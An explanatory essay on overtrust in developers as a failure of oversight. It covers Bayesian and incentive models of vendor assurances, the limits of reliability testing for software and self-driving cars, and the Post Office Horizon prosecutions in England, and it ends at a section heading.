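# Overtrust in developers as a failure of AI oversight

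## What it means to trust the developer instead of the system

Overtrust in developers is a failure of oversight in which a regulator, court or buyer trusts an organisation's claims about its own product more than the evidence justifies. The problem predates AI and has arisen in aircraft certification, in criminal trials that depended on accounting software, and in purchases of many kinds of complicated machine. It has become pressing again with AI because the companies that build AI systems often also test them and write the reports about their safety.

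The *developer* is the organisation that builds a system and vouches for it, such as a manufacturer or software vendor. An *overseer* is anyone who must decide whether the system is fit for use. *Deference* means accepting a developer's claim without any evidence that could have shown it to be false, which can be sensible. *Overtrust* is never sensible, because it means relying on someone or something more than the evidence of their reliability warrants.

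Suppose a benefits agency wants software to pick out fraudulent claims. A vendor claims in its bid that its fraud detector is 99% accurate. The agency's procurement officer copies the figure into the approval file, and the agency starts using the detector without having tested it on any old claims.

A caseworker sees that the detector has flagged a claimant, glances at payslips that plainly explain the discrepancy, and stops the payments anyway. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring work, people with this bias have missed problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have also acted on its bad advice. The procurement officer made a different mistake earlier, before the detector had produced any output, by believing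 the company that developed it.

These mistakes can occur separately. An agency could test the detector properly, find that it is right 99 times in 100, and still employ caseworkers who accept its result in the hundredth case without question. Testing might even make that worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among cadets at the United States Military Academy, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Conversely, careful caseworkers may be using a detector that their agency bought on a promise. They will catch some of the wrong flags, but they will never see the frauds that the detector missed. Training and better screens can help a caseworker, but the procurement officer lacked evidence from a source other than the vendor.

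### Trust by proxy

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. *Keep Trusting* reports an objection from Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, answer with what they call the duality of trust, in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

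*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trusting an AI model as believing that it will keep to some "contract", such as classifying claims correctly or not discriminating by race, and accepting the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. This suggests an experiment in which one changes the ability and sees whether the trust changes. If someone replaced the agency's fraud detector with a worse one but left the sales brochure alone, confidence at the agency would not change.

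But Jacovi and colleagues do not extend this test to trust that runs through the developer. They call this interpersonal trust by proxy, in which the user trusts some people and therefore trusts what those people made. They argue that nobody can define "warranted" so neatly for trust between people, because a capable and well-meaning person may still fail through bad luck, such as catching a cold. Overtrust in a developer still makes sense as a concept if trust is judged by the evidence the overseer had, not by how things turned out. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) judge it this way in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, where they count trust as justified if it is well-founded in light of the evidence presented. By their standard, the agency has overtrusted the vendor even if the detector turns out to be excellent.

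Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, also separate two grounds for trusting a company. One is competence, or whether the company can build what it promises. The other is motive, which they call alignment, meaning the fit between the company's interests and values and those of the user. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews older research on online vendors that further splits motive into benevolence and integrity.

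The distinction between trusting developers' motives and trusting their competence is easy to lose. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages answers to both kinds of question into one score. It combines whether people think the creators of large language models put safety over profits (motive), whether they think the creators of an AI can control all its versions (competence), and how much they trust companies in general. A respondent who thinks developers are well-meaning but incompetent can therefore score the same as one who thinks they are competent but greedy, even though the two would want quite different things from a regulator.

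### Lying, leaving things out, and not knowing

A vendor with a bad motive can lie, for example by claiming 99% in its bid when its engineers measured 91%. Penalties for false statements are aimed at this case.

A developer can mislead by omission without saying anything false. If one benefit claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that flags no claims is right 99% of the time. A vendor who reports a fraud detector's accuracy but not how many frauds it caught has given the agency a true but nearly useless figure. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards for AI governance, lists the usual forms of the problem: developers disclose the favourable metrics, leave out unfavourable information, or evaluate on test sets that do not represent real use.

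Sincere ignorance is harder to guard against. Suppose the vendor scored its detector against the results of past fraud investigations. The detector would then earn a point each time it repeated an investigator's false accusation. Everyone at the company could believe the 99% figure even though it is wrong. Manzini and colleagues remark that the literature on trust in AI often neglects misplaced trust in developers' competence. This neglect matters because an overseer who asks only whether a company is honest has not checked whether it is competent.

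### From the engineer to the overseer

Even when people measure a system honestly and competently, some information is lost before it reaches the person who must act on it. The vendor's engineers know the most, including which claims went into the test, which results looked odd, and which part of the program they would rather not discuss. Much of this is never written down, either because it is hard to put into words or because the engineers deliberately leave it out. Baruch Fischhoff, in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some experts dislike stating their uncertainty because they feel that doing so conveys more precision than they have. When they don't state it, the decision-maker must guess how strong the evidence is.

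Managers receive a summary, and the summary can drift a long way from what the engineers think. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
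| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's own engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

NASA's managers estimated the risk to be more than three hundred times lower than their own engineers did. The manufacturer's engineers also estimated it to be about thirty times lower than NASA's engineers did, so an overseer who bypasses the managers and talks to engineers may still get the developer's point of view.

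Feynman estimated the risk from the engines' operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, which gives a 1 in 500 chance of a new surprise per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet fixed. This estimate is crude, and some engine failures would not have ended a mission, but it is hard to reconcile with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman left open whether the managers were exaggerating or sincerely believed their figure. If they believed it, they must have communicated very little with their engineers.

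Doubts can also be lost when every document is in order. In 2003, before the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, NASA's managers had to judge whether a piece of foam had damaged it during launch, and they relied on studies by the contractor Boeing. Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data, told The New York Times (2003) that the managers received a filtered version of executive summaries, "like a double filtering". The slides included the conclusion that the foam had probably done no harm, but also the fact that it was 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested.

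Sales staff work from the managers' version and tend to drop the conditions, so "right on 99% of the claims in our March test" becomes "99% accurate". A witness or an auditor may then vouch for the system after reading the company's documents. This adds a professional reputation but no new observation, and an overseer can easily count the same figure twice, once from the company and once from the expert. That may happen in a courtroom like those that heard the British Post Office's cases built on its Horizon accounting software. By this stage, there may be nobody in the room who knows who tested the system or what they measured.

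The public is even further removed from the system. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that ordinary people cannot assess the many AI systems that affect them, so their trust has to rest on institutions that make and enforce rules. In our invented case, a claimant who assumes that the agency checked the detector is trusting the vendor without knowing it.

### Why overseers defer

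Overseers still have respectable reasons to defer to developers. The best is that developers know more. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of how American regulators certify aircraft, John Downer (2009) argues that applying technical rules always takes judgement. Someone has to decide which test is representative and what counts as passing, and doing that well takes years of working on the machine. Even a regulator with unlimited funds would lack that experience. So regulators assess the people who build the aircraft instead of the aircraft itself. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX later cast serious doubt on this approach.

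Sometimes an overseer cannot find out what there is to check. When a company sells an AI system, users and outside researchers soon learn something about it, but the overseer loses that source of information if the company runs the system only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular legal problem in which a regulator needs facts such as computing power and capabilities to establish jurisdiction over a system, but cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because the vendor's training data may contain claimants' private records, and fraudsters could use a fraud detector's leaked rules to avoid detection.

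Requiring proof from developers instead of trusting them also has drawbacks. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration held that developers should have to prove their claims. But it judged mandatory certification of every AI system impractical because AI will end up in so many products, and it reported a concern that compulsory licensing would favour large established firms over new ones. Refusing to believe developers can also harm people if they go without a system that works.

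Defenders of deference add that developers want safe products as much as anyone does. This is credible in aviation. Downer recalls that a run of well-publicised DC-10 accidents frightened off passengers and then airlines, and that the airliner's maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. But he also notes that manufacturers stake the whole company on a new design and face market pressure, and that nobody would need certification if self-interest were enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom he cites, thought aviation was unusually lucky because its victims are visible, die at once and sometimes include influential people. The victims of a bad fraud detector are scattered and mostly poor, and many may never learn why their payments stopped, so the vendor can go on selling it for years.

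Downer's argument from know-how does not transfer well to the fraud detector either. Catastrophic airliner failures are so rare that no practical amount of testing can measure their rate in advance, so the regulator has to judge how carefully the builders worked. A fraud detector makes decisions every day, and the agency has a large archive of old claims to test it on. Checking the 99% figure takes a few weeks of staff time and no special knowledge of the software. The case for deference is strong for some of a developer's assertions and weak for others, and an overseer cannot tell which are which from the developer's general expertise.

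### What counts as checking

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim about a system or a company is true. The agency would verify the vendor's 99% figure by running the detector on, say, 2,000 closed claims and comparing the results with what its most experienced staff conclude from a fresh reading of the files. An *audit* is a broader, systematic examination by a qualified outside party that ends in a stated conclusion. It might cover the 99% figure, how the vendor gathered its data, and how it handles complaints.

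Neither word specifies where the evidence came from. *Independent evidence* is evidence whose content the developer did not produce, select or control. If the vendor supplies the test results, it has produced the evidence. If the agency supplies the 2,000 claims but the vendor may set aside those it considers unsuitable, the vendor has selected the evidence. If the vendor runs the test on its own machines and sends back a score, it has controlled the evidence.

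Technical safeguards do not remove the need to trust the developer. *Position* distinguishes the integrity of a record from its truthfulness. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered a test report since the vendor signed it, but not that the report is true. Explanations of how a system reaches its decisions have a similar weakness. Duenser and Douglas observe that a user must still trust the developer that the explanation matches what the system really does, whereas seeing the system's actual operation reduces the need for that trust. An audit based only on the vendor's signed logs and explanations may therefore be thorough but contain no independent evidence.

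## How much a developer's assurance should count

An assurance is evidence only if the developer would have been less likely to give it for a bad system. Suppose the benefits agency thinks there is a probability p that the fraud detector is reliable, and then the vendor vouches for it. Assume that developers of reliable systems always vouch, and that developers of unreliable ones vouch with probability q. A share p of the vendors the agency might be dealing with have a reliable system and vouch for it. A share (1 − p)q have an unreliable system and vouch for it anyway. After the assurance, the agency should therefore believe that the detector is reliable with probability

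p / (p + (1 − p)q)

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. If p = 0.8 and nine in ten developers of unreliable systems would vouch for them (q = 0.9), the agency's confidence should rise only to about 0.82. If one in ten would (q = 0.1), it should rise to about 0.98, though the vendor may use the same words in both cases. When q = 1, the assurance should not change the agency's confidence at all.

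An overseer also needs a basis for that earlier belief. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for judging a development method by its track record. If an overseer knows only that the method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes give the 0.8 used above, and ten give about 0.92. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

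Ignorance raises q just as dishonesty does. Let d be the chance that the developer of an unreliable system discovers the problem, and let l be the chance that a developer who has discovered it vouches anyway. Developers who discover nothing all vouch, so q = (1 − d) + dl. This gives q = 0.9 both for a perfectly honest vendor whose tests catch one bad detector in ten and for a vendor who always knows the truth but lies about bad detectors nine times in ten. Even if the agency would much rather do business with the honest vendor, it should give their assurances equal weight.

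The honest vendor must catch nine in ten bad detectors to bring q, the chance that it vouches for a bad one, down to 0.1. The agency could ask which products the vendor has held back after its own tests, since a vendor that has never held one back may have q = 1.

### Ten documents from one source

The vendor may send ten documents in favour of the detector, including a brochure, a test report and a letter from its chief engineer. Suppose that the vendor of an unreliable detector would have had an even chance of producing each one. If those chances were independent, such a vendor would produce all ten about once in a thousand times, and the agency's confidence that the detector is reliable should rise from 0.8 to more than 0.999. But if all ten repeat the result of one test, the first document should raise confidence to 0.89 and the other nine should not change it.

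Evidence from different people can overlap as well. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), discuss having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, so that one version's mistake does no harm. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. An outside expert who scores the fraud detector against the same old investigations the vendor used may likewise repeat the vendor's mistake.

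Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also show how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and that two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

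### When honesty pays

A vendor who makes a false claim gains B if nobody finds out. With probability a somebody does, and the vendor loses B and pays a penalty F as well. The expected gain from lying is (1 − a)B − aF, which is zero or less when

a ≥ B / (B + F)

If the contract is worth $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, lying does not pay as long as the chance of detection is at least one in five. If the chance is only one in twenty, the penalty has to be at least $190 million. With no penalty, lying pays unless detection is certain, because a vendor that is caught only has to hand back the gains, which leaves it no worse off than if it had told the truth.

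In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who faces no penalty for false statements and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things.

Suppose, for example, that a detector's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agency sets its reliance equal to the quality it expects. The vendor always wants reliance to be 0.1 higher than the detector's actual quality. If the agency believed exact figures, a vendor with a detector of quality 0.5 would report 0.6, so the agency can't take such figures at face value. The most it can learn is whether the quality is above or below 0.3, and it would respond with reliance of 0.65 or 0.15,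 the midpoints of those ranges. A vendor with a detector of quality 0.3 wants reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and all other vendors do best by truthfully reporting whether their detector is above or below 0.3. If the vendor wants reliance to be 0.25 higher than the actual quality, the agency can't believe even this report.

So it would be wrong to dismiss every assurance that a developer could give falsely without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it. But a vendor who wants the sale however bad the detector is has no reason to report honestly, so q is 1. The agency can do better by getting the claim in a form that exposes the vendor to a penalty for lying. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, notes that people usually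 communicate through several channels and that misrepresentation can be penalized in some of them. A figure in a signed warranty should therefore count for more than the same figure in a brochure.

Other economists assume that the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. In these models, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. The receiver can therefore learn from silence. If the agency knows the vendor counted the frauds its detector missed, but the vendor leaves that number out of its bid, the agency should assume the number is bad.

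The honesty condition fails when the vendor is sincerely wrong. A vendor who believes its own 99% figure expects no penalty, however large F is. Penalties reduce l but don't directly raise d. They could lower d if the law punishes only deliberate falsehoods, since a company that avoids testing its product has no test results to hide.

It also fails when nobody imposes the penalty. If courts impose the $40 million in only half the cases where someone exposes the lie, the chance of exposure has to be one in three instead of one in five. Exposure becomes unlikely when a system's errors look like somebody else's fault, as when Horizon reported false shortfalls in the accounts of Post Office branches.

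Finally, the employees who write a company's bids may have different incentives from the company. A salesperson may earn a $100,000 commission on the contract and expect to be working elsewhere by the time anyone checks the figure, while the $40 million penalty would fall on the shareholders. An engineer who reports a fault may be blamed for the delay, even if it saves the company from ruin. An overseer therefore needs to know whether honesty benefits the person who signed the claim, even after establishing that it benefits the company.

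### How much testing a reliability claim needs

The overseer could instead rely on testing. If a system fails on a fraction f of trials, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. After n trials with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

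| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 decisions | 300 decisions |
| Fewer than 1 error in 10,000 decisions | 30,000 decisions |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years on one machine) |

The confidence level means that a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only one time in twenty. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. If a hospital has tried a new policy on 100 patients without harm, the limit is 3%, but Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, prefer to estimate the actual risk as 2/(5n), which gives 0.4%. The upper limit is still the better guide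 to whether a developer has demonstrated its claim.

The trials must also resemble real use, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure. Running the detector 30,000 times on the same claim counts as one trial. If those conditions are met, 2,000 old claims are plenty to check the vendor's 99% figure. A detector that is 99% accurate would make about 20 errors on them, and one that is 91% accurate would make about 180.

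At the other extreme, a common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

To show why testing can't establish such a rate in advance, they consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it then runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t + t₀), which is one half when t = t₀. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for another billion. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million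 more must essentially have believed at the start that it would last that long. When a regulator accepts such a claim after a feasible amount of testing, nearly all of its confidence came from something other than the test.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see one failure if the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. The expected time is more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

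Finding and fixing faults helps less than one might hope, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving the ones that testers almost never see. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failure.

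Systems that act rarely but run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet even their one-in-a-billion target. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testers can't use this shortcut.

Self-driving cars fall between the fraud detector and the airliner. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles in the table, and would have to do so without a death. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so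 a comparable test with no injuries needs only 3.9 million miles.

Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the lowest mileage given for deaths. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, but says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Most of its comparisons combine miles driven by many versions of its software, which Waymo defends as normal practice in vehicle safety research. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it provides weaker evidence about a future update.

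Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. The institute's researchers, who used Waymo's mileage figures, found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, The Drive reported in *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers*.

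Some engineers think Kalra and Paddock framed the problem too pessimistically. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that every developer of a self-driving car takes precautions that justify some confidence in it before it reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to that confidence. The post's writer and several colleagues redid the analysis on this basis and still found strong claims hard to prove. The result depended heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify beforehand.

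### What can support a claim besides testing

Simulation can supply far more trials than real use. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Waymo simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results bear directly on deaths, which Waymo hasn't yet driven enough road miles to measure, but Waymo ran the simulation itself.

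Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, such as two parts of a program waiting for each other forever. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system, and the description may leave out something that matters in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

An overseer can carry over some confidence from an older system's record when the new design is simple or differs only slightly from a trusted predecessor. This works best when engineers understand how the parts affect one another. Strengthening one part of a machine can shift the strain to another, and in a large program that has been fixed many times, the next fix may be as likely to do harm as good.

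Much official approval has depended on whether the developer followed good practice. The aviation standard of the early 1990s set no numerical limit for software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depended on its flight software, even though *Design for Validation* quotes the official in charge of avionics acknowledging that they could not fully verify that software. Good practice probably makes software better, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much better, and no agreement among engineers about what failure rate to infer from it.

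Some engineers respond that overseers should stop asking for such numbers, because a demand that nobody can meet invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. An overseer can also compare two sets of good practice only by asking which one makes accidents less likely. Combining several sorts of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but they judge that it still falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

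An overseer can also set rules that don't depend on anyone believing such a claim. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials could support a claim of that failure rate, and the plant's designers had to use separate equipment to provide the rest of the required safety. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes for self-driving cars, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that an overseer could set a less demanding requirement for a system's early years. They regard that as a political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

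## Courts that presume software works

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence of a fault, so they can accept a program's output without any assurance from its developer. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, relying on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty.

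### How proof gave way to a presumption

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof from any party relying on a computer-produced document. The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

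Judges interpreted section 69 leniently. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's tills. The judges held that a witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do and be able to say that it was doing it, but would rarely have to be an expert. Section 69 therefore required someone to vouch for the computer without requiring anyone to examine its software.

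In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section missed the errors that mattered, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from someone entering wrong data. It thought that computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify, and that a person holding a printout from another organisation's computer might be unable to vouch for that computer. It also found the law inconsistent, since an expert could base an opinion on computer output that the court would not admit by itself.

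The complaints about printouts and experts were fair, and better drafting might have addressed them. The argument from complexity is odder, because being unable to certify that a system works is hardly a reason to presume that it does. Horizon later disproved the claim that errors are either obvious or the result of data entry mistakes.

Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000, and an older common-law presumption took its place. In the classic wording given in *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023), courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied the presumption to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

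A speedometer usually goes wrong because a part has worn out, and a driver can check it against another one. A programming error is in every copy of the software from the start, and may have no effect until a user does something unusual. Littlewood and Strigini describe faults that would cause an error on one machine about once in 5,000 years. On a network of 14,000 branches, such a fault would cause nearly three errors a year, usually at a different branch each time. The computer at each of those branches would pass any ordinary check that it was in working order.

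According to the Ministry of Justice, the accused need only show that the software may not have been working correctly to displace the presumption. The party relying on the software must then prove that it was. How easily the accused can raise that doubt in practice depends on who has the evidence.

### Who held the error records

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most Post Office branches, could see the balance on Horizon's screen and count the cash in the safe. If the two differed by £2,000, they could report the difference but not explain it. The barrister Paul Marshall argued in Computer Weekly that the presumption left defendants to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls.

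Engineers at Fujitsu, Horizon's developer, kept records of individual incidents and a Known Error Log that described faults and their symptoms. A defence expert might have used these to match a shortfall to a fault. But English prosecutors decide what to disclose by asking whether material might undermine their case or help the defence. A prosecutor could dismiss a request for all of a system's error records as a fishing expedition unless the defendant could name a relevant error, which was hard to do without the records.

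The Post Office, a state-owned company, brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim decided what to disclose. In later civil litigation, it at first resisted producing the Known Error Log, arguing that the log was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions.

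Civil defendants had the same difficulty. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for about £26,000. Castleton could not afford a lawyer and could not identify a fault in Horizon. In January 2007 the judge concluded that the system had been working properly in all material respects and ordered Castleton to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

### What Fujitsu knew and what the Post Office said

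The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered by then that it could show false losses in a branch's accounts. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. One fault, which engineers named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop one counter's computer from registering what another had recorded. It persisted from 2000 until 2006. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, although the Post Office denied for years that anyone could.

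In every prosecution it brought between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office asserted, expressly or by implication, that Horizon's data was wholly reliable. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon was capable of error. The second version, which replaced it in 2010, had similar faults, and employees of both the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's developer, knew about them.

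The Post Office's contracts held subpostmasters liable for shortfalls, and they could not trade into a new accounting period until they had declared that the accounts balanced. Under this pressure, some declared cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. This let the Post Office charge them with false accounting and treat the false declaration as a sign that they had stolen the money.

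Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, faced a theft charge over a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. Prosecutors dropped the charge after Hamilton agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay the money, on terms that kept criticism of Horizon out of court. A plea like this left no record of a dispute about the software, so the next defendant seemed to be the only one with a complaint.

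### Gareth Jenkins and the Misra trial

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, did dispute the software. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000, and the case came to trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. She admitted false accounting but denied theft. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, testified for the prosecution about the system's reliability.

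The defence had learned of the Callendar Square fault from an earlier case. Jenkins told the jury that engineers had since fixed it and that there was no sign of it in Misra's branch. Jenkins did not mention the "receipts and payments mismatch", a fault in the new version of Horizon that had affected about 60 branches. Jenkins had described it in a note weeks before, and Fujitsu and Post Office staff had met to discuss the fault that autumn. The record of their meeting lists the risks if the fault became widely known, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and an effect on legal cases in which branches disputed its data. A report on the fault reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers on 8 October, three days before the trial began.

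The mismatch could not have caused Misra's shortfall, which arose under the older version. But the prosecution relied on a general claim about Horizon, and the fault was evidence against it. The jury would also have learned that Fujitsu could discover a fault affecting dozens of branches that the branches could not identify themselves.

In summing up, the judge told the jurors that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. The judge then asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a "fundamentally robust and reliable" system that thousands of post offices had used for years. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and she went to prison on a 15-month sentence, with the usual early release. One of the Post Office's lawyers wrote to colleagues that they hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

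Wide use was weak evidence that Horizon was reliable. Thousands of branches had used it, but the Post Office treated their complaints as signs of error or dishonesty by subpostmasters. A fault in Horizon would therefore add to the convictions without harming its reputation.

### The Clarke Advice and the appeals

In 2013 Jenkins told Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants investigating Horizon for the Post Office, about two bugs in the system. Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, compared this with Jenkins's witness statements. In an advice dated 15 July 2013, now known as the Clarke Advice, Clarke concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to disclose them, in breach of an expert's duty to the court. Clarke wrote that the Post Office should not use Jenkins as a witness again and had breached its own duties as a prosecutor. In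 a second advice that August, Clarke recorded hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of meetings about problems with Horizon.

Jenkins told the Inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties. If so, the Post Office's lawyers were partly at fault, since they had presented an engineer employed by the developer to juries as an expert.

The Post Office stopped prosecuting subpostmasters on Horizon evidence that autumn, but it did not send the Clarke Advice to the people it had already convicted. It kept defending Horizon in civil litigation brought by about 555 claimants. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials about Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He held that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, that the first version of Horizon had been far from robust,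 and that Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely.

Jenkins did not give evidence at that trial. The Post Office instead called other witnesses, some of whom relied on what Jenkins had told them. An opposing lawyer could cross-examine them about their statements, but could not ask Jenkins how he knew what he had told them.

The appellants' lawyers first received the Clarke Advice in November 2020. In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It upheld the other three because Horizon's data had not been essential to them. The Post Office accepted that the 39 appellants had not had fair trials, but defended its decision to prosecute 35 of them. The court ruled against it in all 35 cases. The judges said that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as a proven loss and had left the accused to show that no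 loss had occurred. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

### Where deference ended and concealment began

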